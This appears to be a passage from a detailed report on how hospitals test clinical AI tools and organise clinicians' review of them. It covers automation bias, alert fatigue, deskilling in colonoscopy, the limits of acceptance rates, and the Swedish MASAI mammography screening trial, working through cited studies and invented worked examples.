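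The hospital can also ask the vendor for results from hospitals of a similar size, along with the definition of sepsis used and when predictions stopped counting. If the vendor can't provide these, the hospital can wait or use a simpler rule that its staff can check by hand.

Shared testing could fill some of the remaining gap. In the 2026 study, each of the four health systems ran the same analysis on its own records, and the researchers combined the results without exchanging patient data. A group of small hospitals could do the same with one analyst, who would write the code once and help each hospital run it. The hospitals would gain common definitions, enough cases to check subgroups, and a way to notice when one hospital's results differ from the others'.

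A shared testing service can't establish who will answer a hospital's alerts at 3 a.m., and a pooled average may hide poor performance at the smallest member hospitals. Sepsis affected 0.9 per cent of visits to the two critical access hospitals and 3.9 per cent of those to the academic centres, so positive predictive value would be lower at the small hospitals even if sensitivity and specificity were identical. The service's findings also apply only to the version and settings it tested. If a vendor runs or funds the service, members should insist on the right to see and publish unfavourable results.

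This work also needs funding. Joyce and colleagues warn that without planned investment, shortages of money and staff with AI expertise could widen existing gaps between health systems. Until a shared service is available, a small hospital's most useful test is probably the month of silent alerts, because it also shows whether the hospital has enough staff to answer them.

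## How workload and trust in the software weaken clinicians' review

A silent test can't measure how often clinicians catch the software's mistakes, because no clinician sees the output. Yet clinicians' review is the main safeguard for most tools, and it can fail in four ways. Clinicians may trust the software too much (automation bias) or get into the habit of dismissing alerts after too many false or unhelpful ones (alert fatigue). They may also have too little time to check each case, or lose the skill to judge cases unaided after months of relying on the software.

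A hospital needs to know whether its clinicians have stopped reading alerts or trust the software too much, because cutting the number of alerts helps only with the first problem.

### Following wrong advice

Clinicians followed wrong computer advice long before language models existed. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which they accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. Doctors did better in a prescribing study cited in *Beyond Time Saved*, where they made their own decision before seeing the automated advice. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct decision in about 5 per cent of cases.

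When clinicians see the AI's recommendation may explain part of that difference. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own view.

The effect was much larger in an experiment on mammography that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and showed them a suggested category for each, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results:

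| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the software's suggestion was wrong. However, the software was fictitious, and radiologists reading test images know that their mistakes won't leave a patient untreated.

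Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested the same thing with a language model. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions if they wished. Half the physicians got unaltered suggestions, while the other half got suggestions in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. About 70 per cent of participants consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

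Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3 per cent. The adjusted difference was 14 points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. These scores appear to average all six cases. If they do, and the whole gap came from the three cases with faulty advice, the loss on those three averaged about 28 points.

Neither experiment compared wrong advice with no advice, so part of each gap may be the loss of help that correct advice would have given. Other studies did make that comparison. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that predictions from a deliberately biased model reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7 per cent, below their accuracy without AI. Adding explanations of the predictions raised it only to 63.9 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. *Cognitive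 reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong advice also lowered accuracy below the starting level.

Some of the loss may be avoidable. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 physicians received suggestions from a newer ChatGPT model, again with errors in three of six cases. Physicians who also saw a rating of each suggestion's likely accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the suggestion alone.

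The experiment closest to everyday hospital work tested whether doctors notice errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. Biro and colleagues (2025) showed 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors. Yet 90 per cent of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy and 75 per cent called them safe, which suggests that clinicians' opinions are a poor measure of a tool's safety.

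The two-thirds figure is rough because it comes from only 20 doctors and four faulty drafts. The study was also a simulation, like almost all others in this field. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language-model advice have used fixed written cases. A doctor at the bedside can examine the patient again, which might expose a wrong diagnosis, but she also gets interrupted.

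### Why rare errors are harder to catch

The researchers planted errors in 22 per cent of the message drafts, 30 per cent of the later mammogram suggestions and 50 per cent of the diagnostic cases in the altered group. No hospital should approve a tool that is wrong that often. The section on authorisation limits includes an invented record for an assistant that drafts orders, in which pharmacists found potentially harmful errors in 0.25 per cent of drafts.

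A doctor who signs 40 of those drafts a day would get a harmful one about every ten working days. In between, she would sign roughly 400 good ones, and checking them would turn up nothing.

The formula for positive predictive value (PPV) applies to a clinician's own suspicions as well as to software. Suppose 80 per cent of harmful drafts and 5 per cent of sound ones strike her as odd. If 22 per cent of drafts are harmful, as in the message experiment, then 82 per cent of the drafts she suspects are harmful. If 0.25 per cent are harmful, the figure drops to 4 per cent, even though she is just as good at spotting errors. She then investigates about 26 drafts for each real error she finds, and after enough false alarms she will probably investigate less often.

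The clinician also gets little feedback. If she signs a software-drafted order with a wrong dose and the patient's kidneys get worse, the illness could plausibly explain the decline, and she may never connect it with the draft.

Checking also seems to the clinician to take a lot of time for each error caught. At 30 seconds a draft, she spends 3 hours and 20 minutes checking for every harmful draft she receives. If she catches one in three harmful drafts, as the doctors in the message experiment did, she spends ten hours for each one she catches.

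A more accurate tool can still be safer even if doctors catch a smaller share of its errors. If 400 drafts a day contain four harmful ones and doctors catch half, two reach patients. If a better tool produces one harmful draft a day and doctors catch only a fifth of them, an average of 0.8 a day reach patients. But a hospital would be mistaken to assume, when deciding what else the tool may do, that doctors will catch as large a share of the rare errors as they did of the common ones.

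These experiments did not vary the error rate, so they cannot show how steeply detection falls as errors become rarer. Measuring this in ordinary use is slow, because if 0.25 per cent of drafts are harmful, a hospital would need an independent check of about 8,000 drafts to find 20 harmful ones.

### Too many alerts

Alert fatigue leads clinicians to ignore correct alerts, the opposite error from following bad advice. This is partly a reasonable response to frequent false alarms. The second Epic model had a PPV of 13 per cent at Michigan, so a nurse who dismissed every alert without looking would be right 87 per cent of the time, but would miss the patients the tool is meant to identify.

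In *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, Modi (2026) argues that AI tools often raise more alerts than older rule-based ones because they update their predictions continuously. On wards and in intensive care this can mean dozens of alerts a shift, and staff must answer many of them in writing. Modi cites research by McDonald and colleagues in which clinicians who received more alerts reported a heavier workload and more emotional exhaustion, even when the alerts had become more accurate.

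That finding describes how clinicians felt and does not show that they missed more patients. Clinicians on busy units would report more exhaustion in any case. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* also cites alert fatigue as a reason acute-care tools are not widely adopted, but its own data come from a survey of 57 clinicians and 11 interviews, which can show what staff think of alerts but little about how they respond to them.

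San Diego's nurses rarely saw a sepsis alert and answered nearly all of them. The low volume may not be the only reason, since researchers at the same university had developed the tool. A convincing study would compare how the same nurses at one hospital respond to the same tool on quiet and busy shifts. Many hospitals could do this analysis, because record systems can log when an alert appeared, what the nurse did and how many other alerts the nurse had that day.

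Hospitals should count alerts from all their tools together. Modi warns that tools from different vendors can run side by side without coordination and produce overlapping alerts or conflicting advice. Suppose a ward has separate tools for sepsis, falls and deterioration, each with six alerts a day and a positive predictive value of 20 per cent. The nurses receive 18 alerts a day, about 14 of them false, while each tool's owner sees only six.

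### Too little time for each case

Clinicians may not have time to check every order properly, however careful they are. Suppose a doctor receives 60 drafted orders in a shift, and checking each one against the patient's allergies, weight and kidney function takes 45 seconds. Checking them all would take 45 minutes. If she has only 15 minutes, she can check 20 properly and sign the other 40 almost unread. She will then catch at most about a third of the errors that only a proper check would reveal.

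Some outputs take much longer to check than others. A clinician can confirm a drafted reply that says "your potassium is normal" with one click, but a summary of a three-week stay may take longer to verify than to write. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research showing that people defer to software more as independent checking becomes harder.

Direct evidence on time pressure is limited. The physicians in Pakistan had over 12 minutes for each case, far more than a ward doctor gets to review a drafted order, and they still followed the planted errors, so lack of time cannot be the whole explanation. Rohan Khera of Yale and colleagues wrote in an editorial, quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, that the usual time pressures would probably make automation bias worse. This is plausible, but the biased-model experiment that the editorial accompanied did not settle it.

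In *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, researchers followed 1,138 emergency department patients for four weeks in two parallel units, one of which had an assistant called SHAKED. Doctors could choose whether to open it, and their use fell from 68 to 30 per cent over the four weeks, according to Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*. The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28 per cent with each extra hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor with an even chance of opening it at noon would have about a 21 per cent chance at 4 p.m.

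Yesil attributes this to exhaustion, but another possible explanation is that doctors near the end of a shift are finishing with patients they already understand. The odds of their opening the tool were also three times as high for radiology consultations, so they seem to have been choosing to use it where they thought it was worth the effort.

The study measured whether doctors opened the software, not how carefully they checked it. But tired doctors skipped SHAKED when they could, which raises a concern about tools that staff can't leave closed. If a drafted order is already waiting for a tired doctor's signature, she can still sign it without checking it.

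*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the record system's logs for 75 healthcare professionals in New York City from October 2023 to August 2024. The professionals used 19.4 per cent of the AI-drafted messages, and better instructions to the model raised the rate from 12 to 20 per cent. NYU researchers found that using a draft cut response time by about 7 per cent, or 20 seconds, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*.

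A 20-second saving could mean that the clinician typed less or thought less. To tell which, researchers would need to compare how long she had the draft and the patient's chart open with whether the reply was right. These studies don't report that comparison. They also don't show whether clinicians accept more drafts on days when the inbox is full.

### Losing skill through disuse

A reviewer has to be able to recognise a wrong answer without the software's help. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes three ways AI could undermine that ability. Deskilling is the loss of a skill someone already has. "Never-skilling" happens when a trainee never learns a skill because the software does the work that would have taught it. "Mis-skilling" means learning something false from the software's errors.

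The main clinical evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. After its introduction, doctors had the software for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

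*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews results from 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4 per cent in 648 examinations done without the software, a fall of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). A possible explanation comes from an earlier study, in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the software was on, perhaps because they were waiting for it to mark something.

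Zhou worries mainly that the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. One known difference strengthens the study's finding: the second period had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so detection should have gone up. But the researchers did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they do most of their examining, and doctors find less when they withdraw it faster.

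The doctors may have rushed some of the later examinations. If about half of the later colonoscopies used the software, the centres did roughly 1,300 in the second three months, up from 795 in the first three. The increase could reflect how the study enrolled patients, or it could mean that the doctors were much busier, in which case workload may explain part of the fall.

*Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, in The ASCO Post, reports a detection rate of 25.3 per cent with the software switched on. This is lower than the doctors' rate before they had the software, even though trials usually find that such software raises detection. Either the doctors' own searching had declined so much that the software could not make up for it, or something else had changed at the centres.

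The study prompted several letters. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that when software does a task reliably, doctors practise it less and turn their attention to other parts of the job. They consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills staff need when the software is unavailable or misleading. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for proper trials. They added that deskilling, if real, could make the software look better than it is, because doctors in a trial's comparison group may have become worse at working without it.

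Okumura and colleagues found a more reassuring result over a longer period in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025). One centre put the software in half its examination rooms for three years, and the researchers compared 4,712 matched patients. Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better at finding them unaided, and weaker ones stayed about the same.

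The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes this study's findings but notes that developers of the software were on the research team and that no beginners took part. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers acknowledge that doctors found invasive cancers in 1.8 per cent of patients examined without the software and 0.7 per cent of those examined with it. They attribute the gap to differences between the patients that their matching missed. If so, similar hidden differences could affect their result on skill.

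A much larger study, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026), covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Detection rose among doctors at every skill level once they had the software. This is good evidence for using it, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement about deskilling because the study doesn't measure how well those doctors would then perform without the software.

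Skill loss in experienced doctors is possible but remains unproven. There is even less evidence about trainees, for whom the harm may be greater. The closest experiment is from outside medicine. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a randomised trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz about the task afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and those without it averaged 67 per cent. The group with the assistant did especially badly on questions about finding errors, which is the skill a reviewer needs.

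Hospital leaders disagree about how much it matters if clinicians come to depend on AI. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Eric Poon of Duke Health: "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable." Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at MetroHealth, recalls worrying that young surgeons trained on keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. He says the technology eventually improved until they rarely needed to.

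Chehade's example is a good argument about tasks that a hospital is ready to hand over completely, but it works less well for review. If the hospital's safety case depends on a doctor noticing that a diagnosis is wrong, she still needs the old skill.

### Extra work and pressure to agree

Hospitals often buy these tools to save time, but the savings are easy to overestimate. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors. The researchers concluded that editing a draft may take longer than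 writing a reply, but they estimated this by comparing texts, not by timing doctors at work.

The New York system also drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 per cent that nobody answered. Glancing at unused drafts can take more time than the used ones save. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 messages, 200 get a reply, and clinicians use the draft for 40 of those. If each used draft saves 20 seconds, they save about 13 minutes. If they spend three seconds glancing at each of the other 960 drafts, they lose 48 minutes.

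Suppose a manager reads only about the 20 seconds saved per message. A clinic that answers 90 messages a day should save half an hour, so she books two more 15-minute appointments. On most days the staff cope. On a day when several drafts are wrong, the time needed to correct them has already been given to other patients, and the quickest way to catch up is to send the drafts as they are. A manager who had planned on shorter stays in the emergency department with SHAKED would also have been wrong, because patients stayed 4.9 hours in both units.

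Modi sees the same conflict when the organisation keeps the efficiency gains instead of putting any into staffing or lighter workloads. Much of the added work is verification. When a tool labels a patient high risk, the clinician may have to open the data behind the score, acknowledge the alert and record whether she agrees, even if she has already examined the patient and made up her mind.

Pressure to agree can also come from how a hospital tracks overrides. Modi reports that some clinicians feel they have to explain more when they ignore the software than when they follow it, especially if someone is monitoring their overrides. For example, a nurse who believes a sepsis alert is wrong might be able to accept it with one click, while overriding it requires a written reason, puts her name on a dashboard, and leaves her open to blame if the patient does have sepsis. She may accept the alert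 even if she doesn't trust the software. Her decision would look like automation bias to an observer, but teaching her about AI's mistakes would not change it.

Modi's article is an opinion piece and gives no figure for how many nurses have had this experience. The nearest survey figures, reported by Lenharo, are about loss of skills instead. In a 2026 US survey, 70 per cent of nurses and 77 per cent of physicians worried about losing their skills by relying too much on AI. A hospital can check its own forms for pressure by comparing how many clicks and written explanations each response requires. It will learn more from interviews if someone other than the nurses' managers conducts them, and union representatives may hear complaints that never reach the AI committee.

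### What a high acceptance rate means

Hospitals can easily calculate how often clinicians accept a tool's output, and a high figure is tempting evidence that the tool is good. Two invented wards use the same software, which is wrong in 50 of every 1,000 outputs:

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 940 of 950 | 905 of 950 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 10 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
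| All outputs accepted | 950 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,000 |
| Acceptance rate | 95% | 95% |

Staff on ward A catch 40 of the 50 errors, and staff on ward B catch five. The acceptance rate is the same because ward B's staff reject outputs almost at random. In general:

Acceptance rate = (share of outputs that are correct × share of correct outputs accepted) + (share of outputs that are wrong × share of wrong outputs accepted)

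When errors are rare, the overall agreement rate barely depends on how many of them reviewers catch. If a tool is wrong once in 400 outputs, the rate would differ by only a quarter of a percentage point between staff who caught every error and staff who caught none. For the same reason, Utah's figure of 91 per cent agreement between physicians and the prescription-renewal software does not show whether the physicians were catching its errors.

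To tell the wards apart, the hospital needs to know which outputs were wrong. Starting with the overrides takes the least work, and a pharmacist could review them in an afternoon or two. She would find that 40 of the 50 overrides on ward A were justified, compared with only five on ward B. The hospital should then check a random sample of accepted outputs, because the overrides don't include the errors that staff accepted. In 200 accepted outputs from each ward, the pharmacist would expect to find about two errors on ward A and nine or ten on ward B. She should reach her own view from the full chart before seeing the software's answer, or she may be prone to the same bias as the staff she is checking.

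Other records are weaker evidence of review. If a clinician signs a 200-word draft after two seconds, she has not read it. A signature after 20 seconds proves little either way, since an experienced doctor may need no longer than that for a simple case. Edits can also be misleading. Clinicians in the message pilots changed nearly every draft they used, but a doctor can rewrite the greeting without correcting a wrong dose.

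Comparing how often staff accept the software's outputs on quiet and busy shifts is more informative than the overall acceptance rate. If they accept 90 per cent on quiet shifts and 98 per cent on busy ones, and the software is equally accurate on both, they are probably checking less when busy. The hospital would first have to rule out that busy shifts bring simpler cases. An update that makes the software less accurate is another natural test, because careful reviewers should start rejecting more of its outputs.

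A low acceptance rate is just as ambiguous. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled SHAKED outputs appropriate, yet by the end of the study doctors were using SHAKED only 30 per cent of the time. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it evidently made little use of its better answers.

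Medical Economics describes research which found that when AI alone did better than people, adding a person to check its work made the results significantly worse. One suggested cause is algorithm aversion, the tendency to override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. This tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. The finding seriously challenges the assumption that review always adds safety, although an average over many cases can hide a few in which the reviewer prevented a death.

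Whether a hospital's reviewers help or hurt therefore depends on how many wrong outputs they stop and how many correct ones they make worse. The live studies of SHAKED and of drafted messages report how often clinicians used the software, but they don't report either of these numbers.

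## Organising review, and deciding when less of it is safe

A clinician's check is a safeguard only if the reviewer has enough time, information that doesn't come from the tool, the competence to recognise a wrong answer, and the authority to reject it without penalty.

Review time is the easiest to measure. A hospital can give several clinicians the same 50 outputs, some with known errors, and record how long each takes to find the errors.

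Clinicians can easily lose the independent information they need to check an AI tool. Pan and colleagues describe a physician whose AI-written summary of a patient's history reads well but omits a recent change of medication. If she checks the tool's suggested diagnosis against that summary, she is still relying on the tool, so she needs to check it against the chart. The same problem arises if she tells a language model what she thinks before asking for its view. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found that a clinician's input can push the model towards good or bad advice, so its agreement with her is not an independent second opinion. One safeguard is to have the model produce a ranked list of diagnoses before she enters her own.

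A competent reviewer understands the AI tool as well as the medicine. For example, a pharmacist who knows that the tool tends to get doses wrong in kidney disease will check those doses first.

Reviewers depend on managers for the authority to overrule the software and for protection from penalties when they do. Modi recommends that hospitals state who has the final say and let clinicians override the software without extra paperwork. Some penalties are unintended. A pharmacist who has to phone a doctor about every order she refuses, and goes home late as a result, will refuse fewer of them. Pan and colleagues suggest rewarding safety as well as speed, and sorting AI-related errors by cause (such as the interface, the data or the model) instead of by who made them.

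### Where to spend limited review time

In this invented example, a clinician has 120 minutes to review 120 AI outputs, 6 of which are wrong. A one-minute check catches 30 per cent of errors and a three-minute check catches 80 per cent, but she has time for only 40 of the longer checks.

| How she spends 120 minutes | Outputs checked | Errors among them | Errors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute on every output | 120 | 6 | 1.8 |
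| Three minutes on 40 well-chosen outputs | 40 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Three minutes on 40 random outputs | 40 | 2 | 1.6 |

Longer checks on fewer outputs catch more errors than a quick look at everything only if the selected outputs contain enough of the errors. Here, the 40 outputs must contain more than 37.5 per cent of all the errors (30 ÷ 80). A random third would contain about 33 per cent, so checking it would catch slightly fewer errors than the quick look.

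The hospital could select outputs for review by type of drug, missing data or the tool's stated uncertainty. It should test the selection rule on past outputs whose errors it knows, because a plausible rule may find no more errors than random selection.

The other 80 outputs take effect without a real check. If the clinician signs them anyway, the hospital has in practice delegated those actions to the software and should state this in its authorisation record. Checking all 120 properly would take her six hours and stop 4.8 errors. That is four more hours than with good selection, to stop 1.6 more errors.

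She should also check a few outputs the rule didn't select, or nobody will notice if the rule stops working. If each day she replaces four of the selected outputs with four chosen at random from the rest, she stops about 3.0 errors a day instead of 3.2. After 50 working days, she has checked 200 outputs that nobody else examines.

### Methods for improving review

Hospitals can choose from several methods, but most of the evidence comes from simulations or from live studies that did not isolate the method.

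| Method | What it can do | Tested in clinical care? |
|---|---|---|
| Recording one's own judgement first | Reduce the tool's influence on the reviewer | Only as part of a larger package, in breast screening |
| Showing uncertainty | Direct attention to doubtful outputs | In use, but mainly tested in simulations |
| Second reader | Catch what the first one missed | Yes, in breast screening |
| Random audit | Measure the errors that reviewers accept | In use, with no good evidence of its effect on patients |
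| Planted test cases | Measure how often reviewers catch errors | Mainly in simulations |
| Caps on alerts | Leave more time for each alert | In use, but rarely tested separately |
| Practice without AI | Preserve the skill to work unaided | Only indirectly, in colonoscopy |

**Recording one's own judgement first.** In *Who Goes First* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's answers immediately, while others saw them only after entering their own. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their answers after seeing the AI's. They took no longer overall, but they found the AI less useful and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

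If the tool is usually better than its users, this independence can reduce accuracy. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research in which suggestions helped physicians who had not yet formed a hypothesis but did little for those who had. So if the hospital relies on the clinician to catch the tool's errors, she should commit to a diagnosis before seeing its output. If it wants the tool to suggest diagnoses she may not have considered, showing her its list early is probably better.

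An interface can limit the extra work by interrupting only when there is something to resolve. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) explored such a design with ophthalmologists. The doctor first records what she sees in a picture of the retina. If neither she nor the software finds anything, a short message confirms this, but if the software finds something she didn't, it highlights the area.

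**Showing uncertainty.** Ratings of each suggestion's likely accuracy improved physicians' scores in the simulated trial described in the previous section. These ratings help only if they are reliable, meaning that about 90 per cent of the outputs labelled 90 per cent certain are right. A hospital can check this with its own records. Explanations are a weaker substitute. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that explanations generated after a prediction don't reproduce the model's actual computation, and that different methods can explain the same prediction in contradictory ways. A persuasive explanation may therefore increase trust in a wrong answer.

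**Second readers.** *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading of mammograms found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. The gain depends on how independent the readers are. Two readers who each catch 80 per cent of errors will together catch 96 per cent if their misses are unrelated, but only 80 per cent if the second simply follows the first. Pan and colleagues would reserve second review for the high-risk cases their triggers identify, and would allow it afterwards if the patient can't wait.

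**Random audit and planted cases.** An audit usually comes too late to help the patient, but it measures how many errors reviewers miss. When errors are rare, an audit takes a long time to find enough of them, and planting errors is faster. If a doctor catches 16 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate is probably between 58 and 92 per cent. The hospital has to be certain that no planted order can reach a patient, so the software should block the order and tell the doctor it was planted as soon as she signs it. The results also tend to overstate how well reviewers normally do, because reviewers catch more errors when errors are more common, and staff who know about the programme will look harder.

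Nurses in San Diego answered nearly all of their few sepsis alerts, but without a comparison group that received more alerts, this doesn't show that a cap on alerts would help. A cap also hides the alerts above it, so if a ward limits itself to ten a day, somebody should review the eleventh and later ones afterwards to see which patients the cap left out.

**Practice without AI.** Pan and colleagues suggest that clinicians practise without AI through simulations, case-based teaching and refreshers linked to their credentials, concentrated on high-risk work. In the three-year colonoscopy study in the previous section, doctors kept working unaided in half the rooms. The results are consistent with a benefit from practice, but the study did not compare doctors who practised with doctors who didn't.

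### MASAI: one radiologist instead of two

The best evidence on deliberately reducing review comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in Sweden. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to that standard or to a procedure in which software decided how many radiologists would read each examination:

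1. The software, Transpara, gave each examination a cancer risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they first read the images without the software's marks on suspicious areas.
4. For the 1 per cent of examinations with the highest risk, they had instructions to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was obviously false.

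The trial's primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The trial had a non-inferiority design, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 20 per cent more interval cancers.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the data on interval cancers.

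| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings, including consensus meetings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers than with standard double reading. The researchers did not time the readings, so the saving in hours is an estimate. In an earlier analysis of about 40,000 women in each group, Lång and colleagues calculated that, at 50 examinations an hour, AI-supported reading would have taken one radiologist 4.6 months less than standard double reading.

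The interval-cancer rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, which ecancer reported as a reduction, but the plausible range runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The trial therefore does not establish that AI prevents interval cancers, only that any increase is probably below the 20 per cent margin, and the top of the range is close to that margin.

The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, yet only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. The next screening round would probably have found some of the remaining 65 or so, and treating those sooner may help. Others might never have harmed the woman. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, although none of the increase was in the lowest grade. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

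In MASAI, the radiologists worked without a second reader for most examinations, but they had an AI risk score for nearly all examinations and marks on suspicious findings in the riskiest 30 per cent or so. A hospital that dropped the second reader without these aids could not cite the trial in support.

### How far the result extends

In an analysis of the first 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues found that examinations with a score of 10 made up 7 per cent of the AI group's total and contained 85 per cent of its screen-detected cancers. This selection was far better than the minimum needed in the invented example above. However, the score is the software's own estimate of how likely cancer is, so a cancer that the software misses gets a low score and only one reader, who can see that score. In a small eye-tracking study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, readers found 71 per cent of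 such cancers unaided and 39 per cent with AI. MASAI's interval-cancer results suggest that any such losses did not outweigh the gains.

An obvious next step would be to remove the remaining reader from the lowest-risk examinations. The 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7 included six detected cancers, about one for every 5,000 readings. Dropping those readings would save roughly two-thirds of the work that was left and miss about 2.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening. But the radiologists also recalled some women because of symptoms such as a lump. Such recalls made up about a quarter of those among women with scores of 1 to 9, and software that analyses only the images would not take those symptoms into account.

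MASAI did not test that step, but a Swedish simulation described in *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* did, using the mammograms of 547 women with cancer and 6,817 without. The researchers concluded that software alone could handle many low-risk examinations and might halve the workload. A simulation on old images can't show how radiologists would behave if they saw only the harder cases.

Researchers have tried smaller changes on live patients. Hernström and colleagues cite prospective studies in Sweden and Hungary in which one reader plus AI found 4 to 5 per cent more cancers than two readers did. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German programme that kept two radiologists for every woman, so its results can't show whether removing one is safe.

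Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) quotes the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez as saying that MASAI was limited to one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced readers. The trial also can't show whether radiologists would lose skill after years of always using AI, because they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read, and so worked without AI in about half their sessions. Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could grow with time.

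### Why a hospital ward is a harder place to test

Several features of breast screening made the reduction testable. Radiologists already counted readings, recalls and cancers, so the researchers knew the normal rates. The image archive could randomise each examination separately. Biopsies and a cancer registry eventually revealed most of the mistakes. The software stayed at version 1.7.0, and examinations it could not process went back to standard reading.

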